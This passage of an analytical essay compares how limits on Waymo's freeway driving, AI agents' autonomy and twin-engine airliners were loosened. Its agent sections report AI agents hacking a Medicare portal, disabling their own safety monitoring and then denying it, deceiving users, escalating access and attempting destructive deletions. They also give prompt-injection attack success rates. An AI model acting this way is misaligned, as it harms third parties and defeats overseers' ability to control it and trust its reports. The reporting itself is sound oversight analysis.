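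The freeway repair seemed to work for about three months. Then, between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to recall documents summarized in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). In one of them, on 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November, another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

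Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes" (filing quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Two days later, California barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

| Date in 2026 | What Waymo's cars did | What happened to the freeway limit |
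|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Entered closed construction zones six times in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered closed lanes in the Bay Area | Waymo restricted it again and paused rides nationwide |
| 25 June | Began returning to freeways with new software | Waymo started lifting the limit |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | Waymo changed the software |
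| 9 November | Three more entries | Limit unchanged for two days |
| 11 November | Left the freeways, except for tests with a person at the wheel | California imposed a ban, and Waymo paused rides elsewhere |

The DMV's spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering places where people were working. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the November incidents came after those in May had already led to restrictions and corrective action. Repetition was therefore central to the decision, since the same kind of failure had come back after Waymo narrowed the scope, repaired the car and widened the scope again.

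The ban also changed who decides when the limit ends. Waymo chose the date of its return in June, but under the November order it must first show the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that this includes proving that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions.

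Outside California, Waymo still decides whether to offer freeway rides. It stopped selling them in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the day of the ban and gave no date for their return, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no permanent remedy for this yet and is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision after a Waymo had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo had finished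 the software update for this second problem on 6 November.

### A good crash record and an imminent hazard

Waymo can answer the regulator with its crash record. It calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. The reduction was 95% for crashes causing serious injury or death and 93% for injury crashes involving pedestrians. Even if Waymo's comparison somewhat overstates how safe its cars are, that would probably not account for all of such a large difference.

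These figures are compatible with the DMV's finding because they average crashes over all the roads the cars used, and most of that driving took place on city streets. The Autopian pointed out that the results of an earlier study, which covered 56.7 million miles, reflected city driving, with many cyclists and pedestrians, more than highway driving. Public freeway rides had begun only about seven months before the end of June, and Waymo suspended them for part of that time.

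An average like this can hide a poor result on a small share of the miles. Suppose freeways made up 5% of the total and human drivers had injury crashes equally often per mile on freeways and city streets. If Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes than humans on city streets, it could have 13% more on freeways and the overall reduction would still be 82%. The 5%, 87% and 13% are invented, and Waymo's true freeway record may be excellent, but readers can't tell from the overall figure alone.

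The crash figures also leave out dangerous events in which nobody gets hurt. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November, so they would add nothing to its crash count. Eleven incidents without a collision are only weak evidence that such incidents are safe. If each one had carried a 24% chance of a collision, there would still have been about a 5% chance that none of the eleven led to one. The evidence is weaker still because several cars entered the same closures, so their outcomes probably weren't independent.

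The DMV was judging one rare situation in which a failure could be unusually severe. Road workers may gain little from safer taxis elsewhere in the city while bearing much of the risk from a car that drives into the lane where they are working.

Hundreds of people die in American work zones every year, nearly always in crashes involving human drivers. The DMV's public explanation relied on the recurrence of Waymo's incidents and did not compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers make the same mistake. Waymo might do well in such a comparison. But a person who misreads a row of cones misdirects only one car, while a fault in the software Waymo's cars share can put thousands of them at risk until someone corrects it or takes the cars off the road. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars made the same error.

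The order is consistent with both findings. California barred Waymo only from the roads where it had found the hazard and left the company's city service alone. Nationwide, that service provides more than half a million rides a week. In Cruise's case, the DMV had suspended the company's permission to run any driverless cars. A regulator that can limit operating scope by type of road can act on a specific danger without ending a service that may be preventing injuries.

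### Koopman's and Reimer's criticisms

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, thinks nobody will know for years how statistical safety turns out at scale. In a reply to a reader of his newsletter, he called Waymo's claims overstated and added that even if they were true, they wouldn't apply to other companies. In the meantime, he expects people to judge driverless taxis incident by incident, including on whether they endanger schoolchildren.

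Koopman's other criticism is about growth. The Next Web quotes him as saying that with a hundred cars, events once rare enough to ignore begin to matter. By Waymo's own numbers, its roughly 4,000 taxis give half a million rides a week, or about 125 each. If the cars mishandle some situation once in a million rides, a fleet of 100 would do so about once in 80 weeks, and Waymo's present fleet would do so about every two weeks. The failure rate per ride is the same, but the company has far less time to fix each fault before it causes another failure. Koopman's test is whether companies can fix problems as fast as they find them, and he said they had not managed to do so with floods and construction zones.

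In December 2025, Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) because its cars would stop for a school bus and then drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo had already updated the software by then. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 cars after more reports of the same behaviour, and Claims Journal notes that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy. Keeping taxis away from school routes at the start and end of the school day would be a crude limit, but it wouldn't depend on the software update working.

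Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised a different problem with the 270 million miles. He told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, so many of those miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. The problem is greatest after an expansion, when both the car and its surroundings are new. It also limits what critics can infer from old failures, since today's software may have corrected them.

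Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point for measuring safety but thinks companies that want to expand should have to be "magnitudes safer". An 82% reduction makes Waymo's rate of injury crashes five to six times lower than the human rate, which is less than one order of magnitude. A regulator that insisted on more could delay a service that already prevents injuries. Reimer argues more persuasively that passengers would trust the companies more if they were open about what the cars can't do and about the remote staff who help when the cars have trouble.

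In its public replies, Waymo cites its overall record and the absence of injuries in the November freeway incidents. It describes the recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments", and says its data confirm that it makes roads safer. This is a reasonable defence of the service as a whole, but it doesn't answer Koopman's question about why cars kept entering closed lanes after two rounds of corrections. Waymo may not have a full answer until it has a permanent remedy.

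### Commercial motive and competition

Waymo wanted to operate on freeways for commercial reasons. The company said in 2024 that freeways mattered for expansion, and it advertised the 2025 launch with airport trips and commutes. It is also under pressure from investors who expect growth. An investment round in February valued Waymo at $126 billion (Faisal, 2026, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*).

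No published document establishes that money determined when Waymo lifted its limits. The June filing describes a software repair followed by a return to freeways. It mentions no commercial reason, but a safety filing would not be expected to. The Miami Herald suggested that Waymo had expanded its freeway service "possibly as pressure builds" from Tesla and Amazon's taxi company, Zoox. That is a plausible guess about motive.

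Some of Waymo's conduct suggests that profit did not always override caution. For years it did not carry paying passengers on freeways, though it knew what those trips were worth. In April and May it imposed limits within a day or so of the incidents, before any state had ordered it to, and in November it gave up freeway fares in three markets where California has no authority. Cruise's collapse may have made such restraint good business. But Waymo also left driverless cars on freeways through five weeks of closed-lane incidents in the autumn, when it could have withdrawn them as it had in May. Outsiders cannot tell whether it was protecting revenue, trusting its repair or slow to see a pattern.

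Competitors meanwhile kept expanding. In the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web, Zoox began charging for rides in Las Vegas, and Tesla added service areas in Texas and Florida and offered a small number of rides without supervision. Tesla approached driverless taxis from the opposite direction to Waymo, by removing the human supervisor within a few limited areas. It then had 42 taxis in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577. In some Tesla taxis, a safety monitor still took the wheel when the car couldn't merge back into traffic, and Tesla did not have to report these interventions the way Waymo reports on its driverless service.

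By December Tesla had overtaken Waymo in the number of driverless taxis registered in Texas, according to Faisal's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report from early that month. Registrations don't show how many rides each company gives, and Waymo remained by far the largest operator in the country, serving 15 cities and six airports. But the *Journal* reported that Waymo's setbacks had slowed its progress and hurt its reputation with riders and on Wall Street. In November, the city council in Washington, D.C. had split 3–3 on whether to allow driverless testing, which ended Waymo's hopes of opening there in 2026. Waymo said the delay would hold back investment and jobs.

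Waymo declined to comment on the *Journal*'s report but has said it is working with California officials to resume freeway service responsibly. As of early December, it had not set a date. While Waymo stays off the freeways, Tesla and Zoox could win passengers who need a faster trip. But if Waymo returns and another lane has to be closed, it could lose far more than those fares.

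## General-purpose agents: how their limits were loosened

Waymo needed California's approval before its cars could carry passengers in a new area, but companies that sell AI agents usually don't need anyone's approval to give them a new tool or let them act without asking permission. They release an update, or add a setting and let users choose. Few filings or orders document these changes, so most of the evidence comes from the companies' announcements and product data.

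Between July 2025 and December 2026, the leading companies let agents work for longer without a person's approval, which raised their autonomy. They also connected agents to email, payment and other accounts, which widened their operating scope.

### Agents that asked first

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carried out tasks through a web browser on its own computer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggested asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent could navigate a shop's website but asked the user to log in. According to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's new agent is here to help you buy tuxedos*, OpenAI had trained it to ask before doing anything with real-world consequences, such as making a purchase. For the time being, it would also refuse high-risk tasks such as banking.

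According to OpenAI, these limits depended on the model's training. A browser that can open a supermarket's website can usually open a bank's too, so the agent had to recognize a banking task and refuse it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs on the user's own computer, where it can edit files and run commands. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the default settings that October let the agent read files but required it to ask before changing one or running almost any command. Anthropic was already warning of "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying attention. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the problem had appeared within weeks.

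Anthropic's remedy was a sandbox, a boundary that the computer's operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can change files in certain folders and connect to approved servers without asking. Anthropic found that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The company had given the agent more autonomy in exchange for tighter limits on its surroundings, the trade proposed in the substitution claim.

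However, a sandbox takes work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring, and that anything requiring access to the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. Programmers often need that access, and many found an easier way to stop the prompts.

### How users loosened the limits

In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise its agents. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

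Many experienced users had switched from approving each step to watching the agent work and stepping in when something went wrong. This suits long jobs in which mistakes build up slowly, but it helps less when a command deletes a folder in a fraction of a second, because the user can only interrupt after the damage has begun.

The rise in automatic approval may reflect growing trust, but Anthropic offers another explanation in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The default settings require approval for each action, so some users may have wanted more independence from the start and taken time to change the settings. People who dislike working this way may also quit long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

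Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is evidence of ability, but a model that fails half of such tasks could do a lot of harm when it fails unsupervised. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it sells the agents.

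Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Users could also write allow-rules, which let the agent run certain commands without asking. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week.

Many of these rules were very broad. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any command and another 43% with rules almost as permissive, such as permission to run any Python program. Python programs can delete files or send them over the internet, so allowing them all removes most of the protection. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had bypassed the checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

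Anthropic provided the settings, but these users chose to loosen them. A programmer who writes a broad rule saves time every day, while the employer or its customers may bear most of the loss if the agent wipes a database. The programmer therefore has the same kind of incentive as a company that pays for only part of the harm it causes. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, found that fatigue with the prompts was leading its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

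These figures are for programmers, who can usually read a command and judge what it will do. They loosened the limits even though they probably understood the risk better than most people who now use agents for shopping and email.

### An automatic check in place of the person

OpenAI had the same problem with Codex, its programming agent. In the default mode, Codex could read files, edit one set of folders and run local commands, but it had to ask before doing anything else. Users who found this frustrating could switch to "Full Access", which removed the limits. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the approval requests made people less safe because they led some to switch to the mode with no protection.

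In April 2026 OpenAI added a third mode in which a separate agent decides whether Codex may cross the boundary. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI illustrate it with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the boundary, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, and Codex found a safer way to continue | 4 |
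| Reviewer refused, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times. With the automatic reviewer it did so three times.

The reviewer approved 99% of the actions it examined, compared with 97% for people using Claude Code. The comparison is loose because the two products send different actions for review, but it shows why a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Most of what a programming agent asks to do is harmless, so even a perfectly attentive person would approve nearly all of it. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a dangerous request and seeing how they respond.

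Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced an automatic check, called auto mode, as an optional preview. Before making auto mode the default, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

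The testers caught the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The published counts give the overlap:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

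Anthropic ran the trial on its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own files are at stake might read more carefully, so 13.6% could understate the share of dangerous commands that real users catch. But even if real users caught four times as many as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than auto mode.

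The company also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the trial because users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged sessions more often in one mode than the other, the comparison across all sessions could be quite different.

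Auto mode did less well on a smaller set of 52 real cases, gathered by Anthropic, in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. An early version missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't necessarily give permission to overwrite its history.

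On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Users who had already set a different default kept it, and large business customers got more time to decide. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### Whether commercial pressure removed a safeguard

On one reading, Anthropic and OpenAI removed human approval because it was bad for business. As agents get faster, waiting for approval takes up a larger share of the total time, and an agent that keeps stopping is hard to sell as something customers can leave running overnight. Anthropic said in its August announcement that auto mode would make models built for long tasks more practical, and that business customers who had adopted it were completing about 25% more pull requests. It also stopped charging business customers for the extra computing that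 auto mode's check requires.

The 25% figure is based on early adopters of the new mode, who may have better programmers or more suitable work than other customers. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention comparing each customer's output before and after the switch, as He and colleagues did for developers. The true gain could be well below 25% and still be enough to make customers want the change.

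On the other reading, the companies replaced a safeguard that had already stopped working. A person who approves 86% of clearly dangerous commands provides little protection, and a quarter of sessions started without any human approval. Auto mode was stricter for users who had been bypassing every check. It also suspends the broadest allow-rules while it is on.

The evidence favours the second interpretation for a typical user, but it also suggests that the old safeguard failed partly because of how the companies had designed it. Claude Code asked users for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, most of them about trivial commands. Users rejected 3% of single commands, but 39% of plans for a whole task. The higher rate suggests that people still read a request when it contains something worth deciding. It doesn't measure how well they detect danger, because people often reject a plan when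 they want something different.

Companies might therefore have kept people involved by asking them less often and about more important things. That would probably have helped, though perhaps not enough, since Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even before they had seen many prompts in a session.

Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for users who already review every action closely, and it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. These users know what they meant by their original request, and misjudging that was auto mode's most common mistake. Users can still review actions manually after the change in default, but new users have to know enough to ask for it.

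How often the agent attempts something dangerous also matters. In the trial, 86% of dangerous commands got past the testers and 11% got past auto mode. Auto mode therefore lets fewer through unless it leads the agent to attempt nearly eight times as many. A 25% rise in output is far smaller than that, but people may start many agents at once and leave them running for hours. Auto mode could then let through as many dangerous commands as tired people did.

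Whether the change was an improvement also depends on what else limits the agent. A company that removed its sandbox because it had auto mode would give up the more dependable limit. Auto mode relies on another model's judgement, which Anthropic accepts will sometimes be wrong.

### Agents with standing access to accounts

During 2026, companies began selling this kind of autonomy to people who don't write software. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which can carry out a task on a schedule or when an event occurs. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* gives the example of an agent that updates a presentation when feedback arrives by email. Users decide what the agent can access and when it needs their approval. Once they grant access, the agent can use it repeatedly, including when they aren't at the computer.

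Meta followed in September with Muse, a personal agent for the general public. Schenck's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) gives sending an email and finding a good price as examples of what a user might ask it to do. Muse makes its own plan and carries it out once the user has authorized the plan, while a separate agent called Sentinel checks that Muse does nothing online without approval. Constantin's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse also books services and negotiates for its users. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026) calls it the centrepiece of Mark Zuckerberg's plan to bring "personal superintelligence" to the billions of people who use Meta's services. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States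 and Canada set up accounts within a month and a half.

Muse is free, and Meta plans to pay for it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). This gives Meta an interest in removing approval steps. Suppose Muse asks before each purchase, and users change their minds one time in ten. Meta loses its commission on each cancelled purchase, even when the prompt has done what it is meant to do and saved the user from buying the wrong thing. There is no public evidence that Meta has weakened approval for this reason, but the incentive will grow with the number of purchases.

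Three weeks after Muse, OpenAI announced its own personal agents, called Dots. A Dot is always available, and users can give it work by text message or through office chat programs such as Slack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that a Dot works through any apps the user has connected and contacts the user only when something needs attention. It must check with the user before installing software, changing a password or permanently erasing data, and users can add their own rules about what it may do.

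The journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot before writing about the launch. It turned down a radio interview that clashed with his schedule and drafted an email to a lawyer. It also helped fill out a form for an insurance broker by finding his lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents. If Newton had withheld access to one of those sources, the Dot might have left the form unfinished. Each missing permission can get in the way of many tasks, so users who want more help have a reason to connect everything.

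OpenAI widened access to Dots within about nine weeks of the launch. At first they were unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, which Forlini suggests may have been because of strict privacy laws. Personal accounts also needed a Pro subscription, which cost $100 a month or more according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 and to those European countries. They are now on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

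OpenAI explained the timing mostly in terms of cost. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the original restriction as a way to save computing power and learn how people used the agents. The company then said that more efficient models had made the wider release possible. A limit set because computing is expensive will probably disappear when computing gets cheaper, even if the agent is no safer.

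The agents themselves also gained access. Comparing Dots with ChatGPT agent shows which of OpenAI's limits have changed:

| | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Dots, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When it works | When the user gives it a task | Continuously, on standing assignments |
| Websites with passwords | Asks the user to log in | Can sign in with stored passwords |
| Purchases | Asks first | Asks first |

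The approval step for purchases has lasted 17 months while other limits have gone. One likely reason is that people notice when money leaves their account, and customers would soon leave a company that lost their money. Purchases are also much rarer than programming commands. Someone who buys three things a week through an agent sees three prompts, each with a price and a description that anyone can understand, so approval may work better here than it did for programmers. It could fail in the same way if agents start making dozens of small purchases a day.

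Access to email and websites creates another risk, because the agent reads text written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in that text to trick the agent into, for example, sending out private files. Keverenge reports that Dots will soon have their own email addresses, which could make them easier for attackers to reach.

Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try 72 such attacks ten times each on several programming agents. The attacks succeeded at these rates:

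| Agent | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's latest Claude models | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest Claude models | Checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic reviewer | 5.83% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Full Access | 19.03% |

The automatic reviewer cut successful attacks on OpenAI's model by more than two thirds. But Anthropic's models resisted attacks better without a check than OpenAI's did with one. At least in this test, the choice of model mattered more than the protection around it. Anthropic commissioned the test, OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time the results came out, and Dots use a later model than GPT-5.6 Sol. The results therefore don't show how easily an attacker could trick a Dot.

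### What agents have done with wide access

OpenAI launched Dots while it was still disclosing serious misbehaviour by its other agents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by 16 October the company had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. Forlini mentions agents that hacked websites and acted in other unintended ways during training.

In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

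The Medicare breach shows how wide access can endanger people who never agreed to use an agent. Someone who connects a Dot to a personal inbox can weigh the convenience against the danger, but the people responsible for the Medicare portal had no such choice. The government didn't know about the breach for about three months. The breach did little harm, but the same access might have allowed much more. An agent without an internet connection could not have reached the portal, however badly it behaved.

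In October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The agents had enough access to change the systems that were supposed to supervise them, so those systems couldn't be relied on to limit what the agents did.

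The false denial matters more as people supervise less, because someone who returns after several hours, rather than approving each action, may have only the agent's summary of what it did. The day before it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done. The company launched Dots with GPT-6 Astra, which it considered much better aligned. Scrapping a finished model is evidence that OpenAI was willing to make some sacrifices for safety. The decision also shows how much people who leave an agent unattended depend on its alignment, since restricting its access to folders or websites would not make its reports honest.

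Anthropic's agents have attempted harmful actions too. Its August announcement describes three that auto mode blocked inside the company. In the first, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the second, an employee asked for read-only access to billing information, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the third, during a long session, Claude tried to shut down some programs and delete others on a scale that would have destroyed training work running on hundreds of chips. All three began as ordinary tasks and became dangerous because the agent had access to so much when its first attempt failed or it chose too drastic a method.

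Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine, and Anthropic says it makes its developers more productive. According to the company, better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage a failure could do has grown. It adds that as agents take on the work of whole teams, the balance of risk and reward "tips heavily toward adoption" because of what would be lost by not using them, provided the products can be made safe. In April 2026, however, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged the potential damage too great.

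The 19 published cases show that an agent can cause harm well outside its assigned task when its access extends that far. They can't show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks they completed without trouble, or that these agents are worse than those of a company that publishes less. Many of the cases come from training and testing, where developers deliberately push models into difficult situations, so customers may see such behaviour much less often. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access during its most advanced training, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, while giving the agents it sells access to more of their users' accounts.

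## What makes a limit last

How long a limit lasts depends partly on who can lift it and what they would gain by doing so. OpenAI chose to keep its most advanced training runs off the live internet, and it could reverse that decision next month. California's ban on driverless Waymo cars on freeways is harder to undo, because Waymo must satisfy the DMV first.

| Who can lift the limit | Who gains if they do | Who is likely to notice | What it takes to restore it |
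|---|---|---|---|
| A user | The user, who saves time | Often nobody else | Changing a setting back |
| The company | The company, and customers who want more | Staff, and outsiders if the company announces it | A management decision that may cost sales |
| Insurers and courts, by making harm cheaper for the company | The company, and an insurer that collects more in premiums than it pays out | An insurer that checks, or a court after an accident | A higher premium, a refusal of cover or a judgment |
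| A regulator | The company and its customers | Anyone who reads the approval | An order, and evidence to support it |

Users and companies can lift a limit fastest, and they usually gain most from doing so. The programmers who let Claude Code run any command, for example, didn't need anyone else's agreement.

Insurers and courts rarely forbid a company to widen its scope, but they can make it pay for any harm that results. A regulator earns no revenue from a wider scope, but it still faces pressure from companies and their customers, and it gets little credit for the accidents it prevents.

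### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation has decades of experience with a regulator widening a limit under commercial pressure. American rules used to keep two-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at the plane's speed on one engine. Planes with more engines could take more direct routes across oceans. As engines improved, there was "increasing pressure from the airline industry" to relax the rule, according to *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. ETOPS is the FAA's name for flights beyond the usual limit.

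The FAA relaxed the limit in steps:

| Year | Time allowed from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1977 | 60 minutes | No set rate | None |
| 1977 | 75 minutes | No set rate | Caribbean only |
| 1985 | 120 minutes | About 0.05 | A year's experience with the same plane and engine |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | A further year of flying at 120 minutes |
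| 2000 | 207 minutes | 0.02 | North Pacific only, when conditions rule out a 180-minute route |
| 2007 | 240 minutes or more in some regions | 0.01 | Satellite voice link to the ground |

The rates for 120 and 180 minutes come from the FAA's 1988 guidance. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, gives the 0.01 rate for approvals beyond 180 minutes. Each rate is a 12-month average for all planes worldwide of one type with one type of engine. A plane that qualified for 120 minutes at the 0.05 rate also needed a list of repairs that would lower the rate to 0.02.

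The thresholds compensate for the longer flights. Suppose one engine stops at the farthest permitted point, and engines fail independently. The chance that the other engine also fails during the diversion is 1 in 10,000 at the 0.05 rate and two hours, about 1 in 17,000 at 0.02 and three hours, and 1 in 25,000 at 0.01 and four hours. The plane can therefore fly twice as far from an airport with less than half the risk of losing its second engine during the diversion.

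Engine shutdowns are a good measure for this kind of rule because they are much more common than crashes. The FAA normally wants at least 250,000 engine-hours of service before it approves a plane based on its service record. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, that would include about five shutdowns, which gives engineers some failures to study before a plane loses both engines.

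The rule also gave airlines and manufacturers a commercial reason to make engines more reliable, because they had to improve the system to widen its scope. Two-engine ETOPS flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had once thought possible. The FAA credits better designs and aggressive maintenance aimed at keeping the rate below the maximum.

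### Weaknesses in the airliner rules

The calculation above assumes that the engines fail independently. In 1983 an airliner landed without power because it had taken on too little fuel, and in 2001 another did so after a fuel leak that its crew hadn't noticed. On each flight, both engines stopped for the same reason, so a low shutdown rate would not have helped. The 2007 rule requires a low-fuel warning on newly approved designs. Cars or agents that share software can also fail together from a single cause.

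The rule also had to cover diversions unrelated to engines, such as those for fires and medical emergencies, and the United States military had abandoned Pacific airfields that airliners might have needed. The FAA therefore extended some ETOPS requirements to passenger planes with three or four engines when they fly more than 180 minutes from an airport. Operators objected that 35 years of experience showed the rules were unnecessary, but that experience came from planes that seldom flew so far from an airport, and it was not evidence that the plan for an emergency would work. In a Boeing study of a 16-hour flight, a four-engine plane that lost cabin pressure between roughly 7 and 12 hours after take-off would not have had enough fuel to reach either end of the route at a safe altitude.

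After the FAA approves a plane, it keeps monitoring the engine shutdown rate. It can order repairs, shorten an airline's permitted diversion time or withdraw approval altogether. But it won't withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. An airline with ten two-engine planes, each flying ten hours a day, accumulates 73,000 engine-hours a year. One shutdown puts its rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above the limit of 0.01, and keeps it there for a year. An airline with 100 such planes could have seven shutdowns and remain below the limit. The FAA therefore looks for a common cause before it acts, which is fair to small airlines but delays the return of tighter operating limits.

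The industry also helped write the rules. The FAA had a working group of more than 50 people draft the 2007 proposal, and published the result "largely unchanged". The group included representatives of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' unions and organizations for the families of accident victims. Boeing, which makes long-range twin-engine planes, welcomed the chance for them to fly the best routes between "virtually any two points on earth".

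The FAA had already loosened its evidence requirements. When Boeing introduced the 777, the agency created a way to approve a plane for ETOPS before it had carried passengers. The manufacturer had to show that it had removed design flaws found in earlier planes, run demanding tests, and track problems closely once the plane entered service. This may be a good substitute for a service record, but it relies more on engineers anticipating what can go wrong.

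A regulator could try something similar with AI agents, for example by counting how many times per thousand tasks an agent tries to cross a boundary. Agents complete tasks quickly, so the evidence would build up much faster than engine-hours. However, companies replace their models every few months, and one model's record may be weak evidence of how the next will behave. Unlike an engine, a capable model might also recognize a test and behave better during it.

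### Claude Mythos Preview

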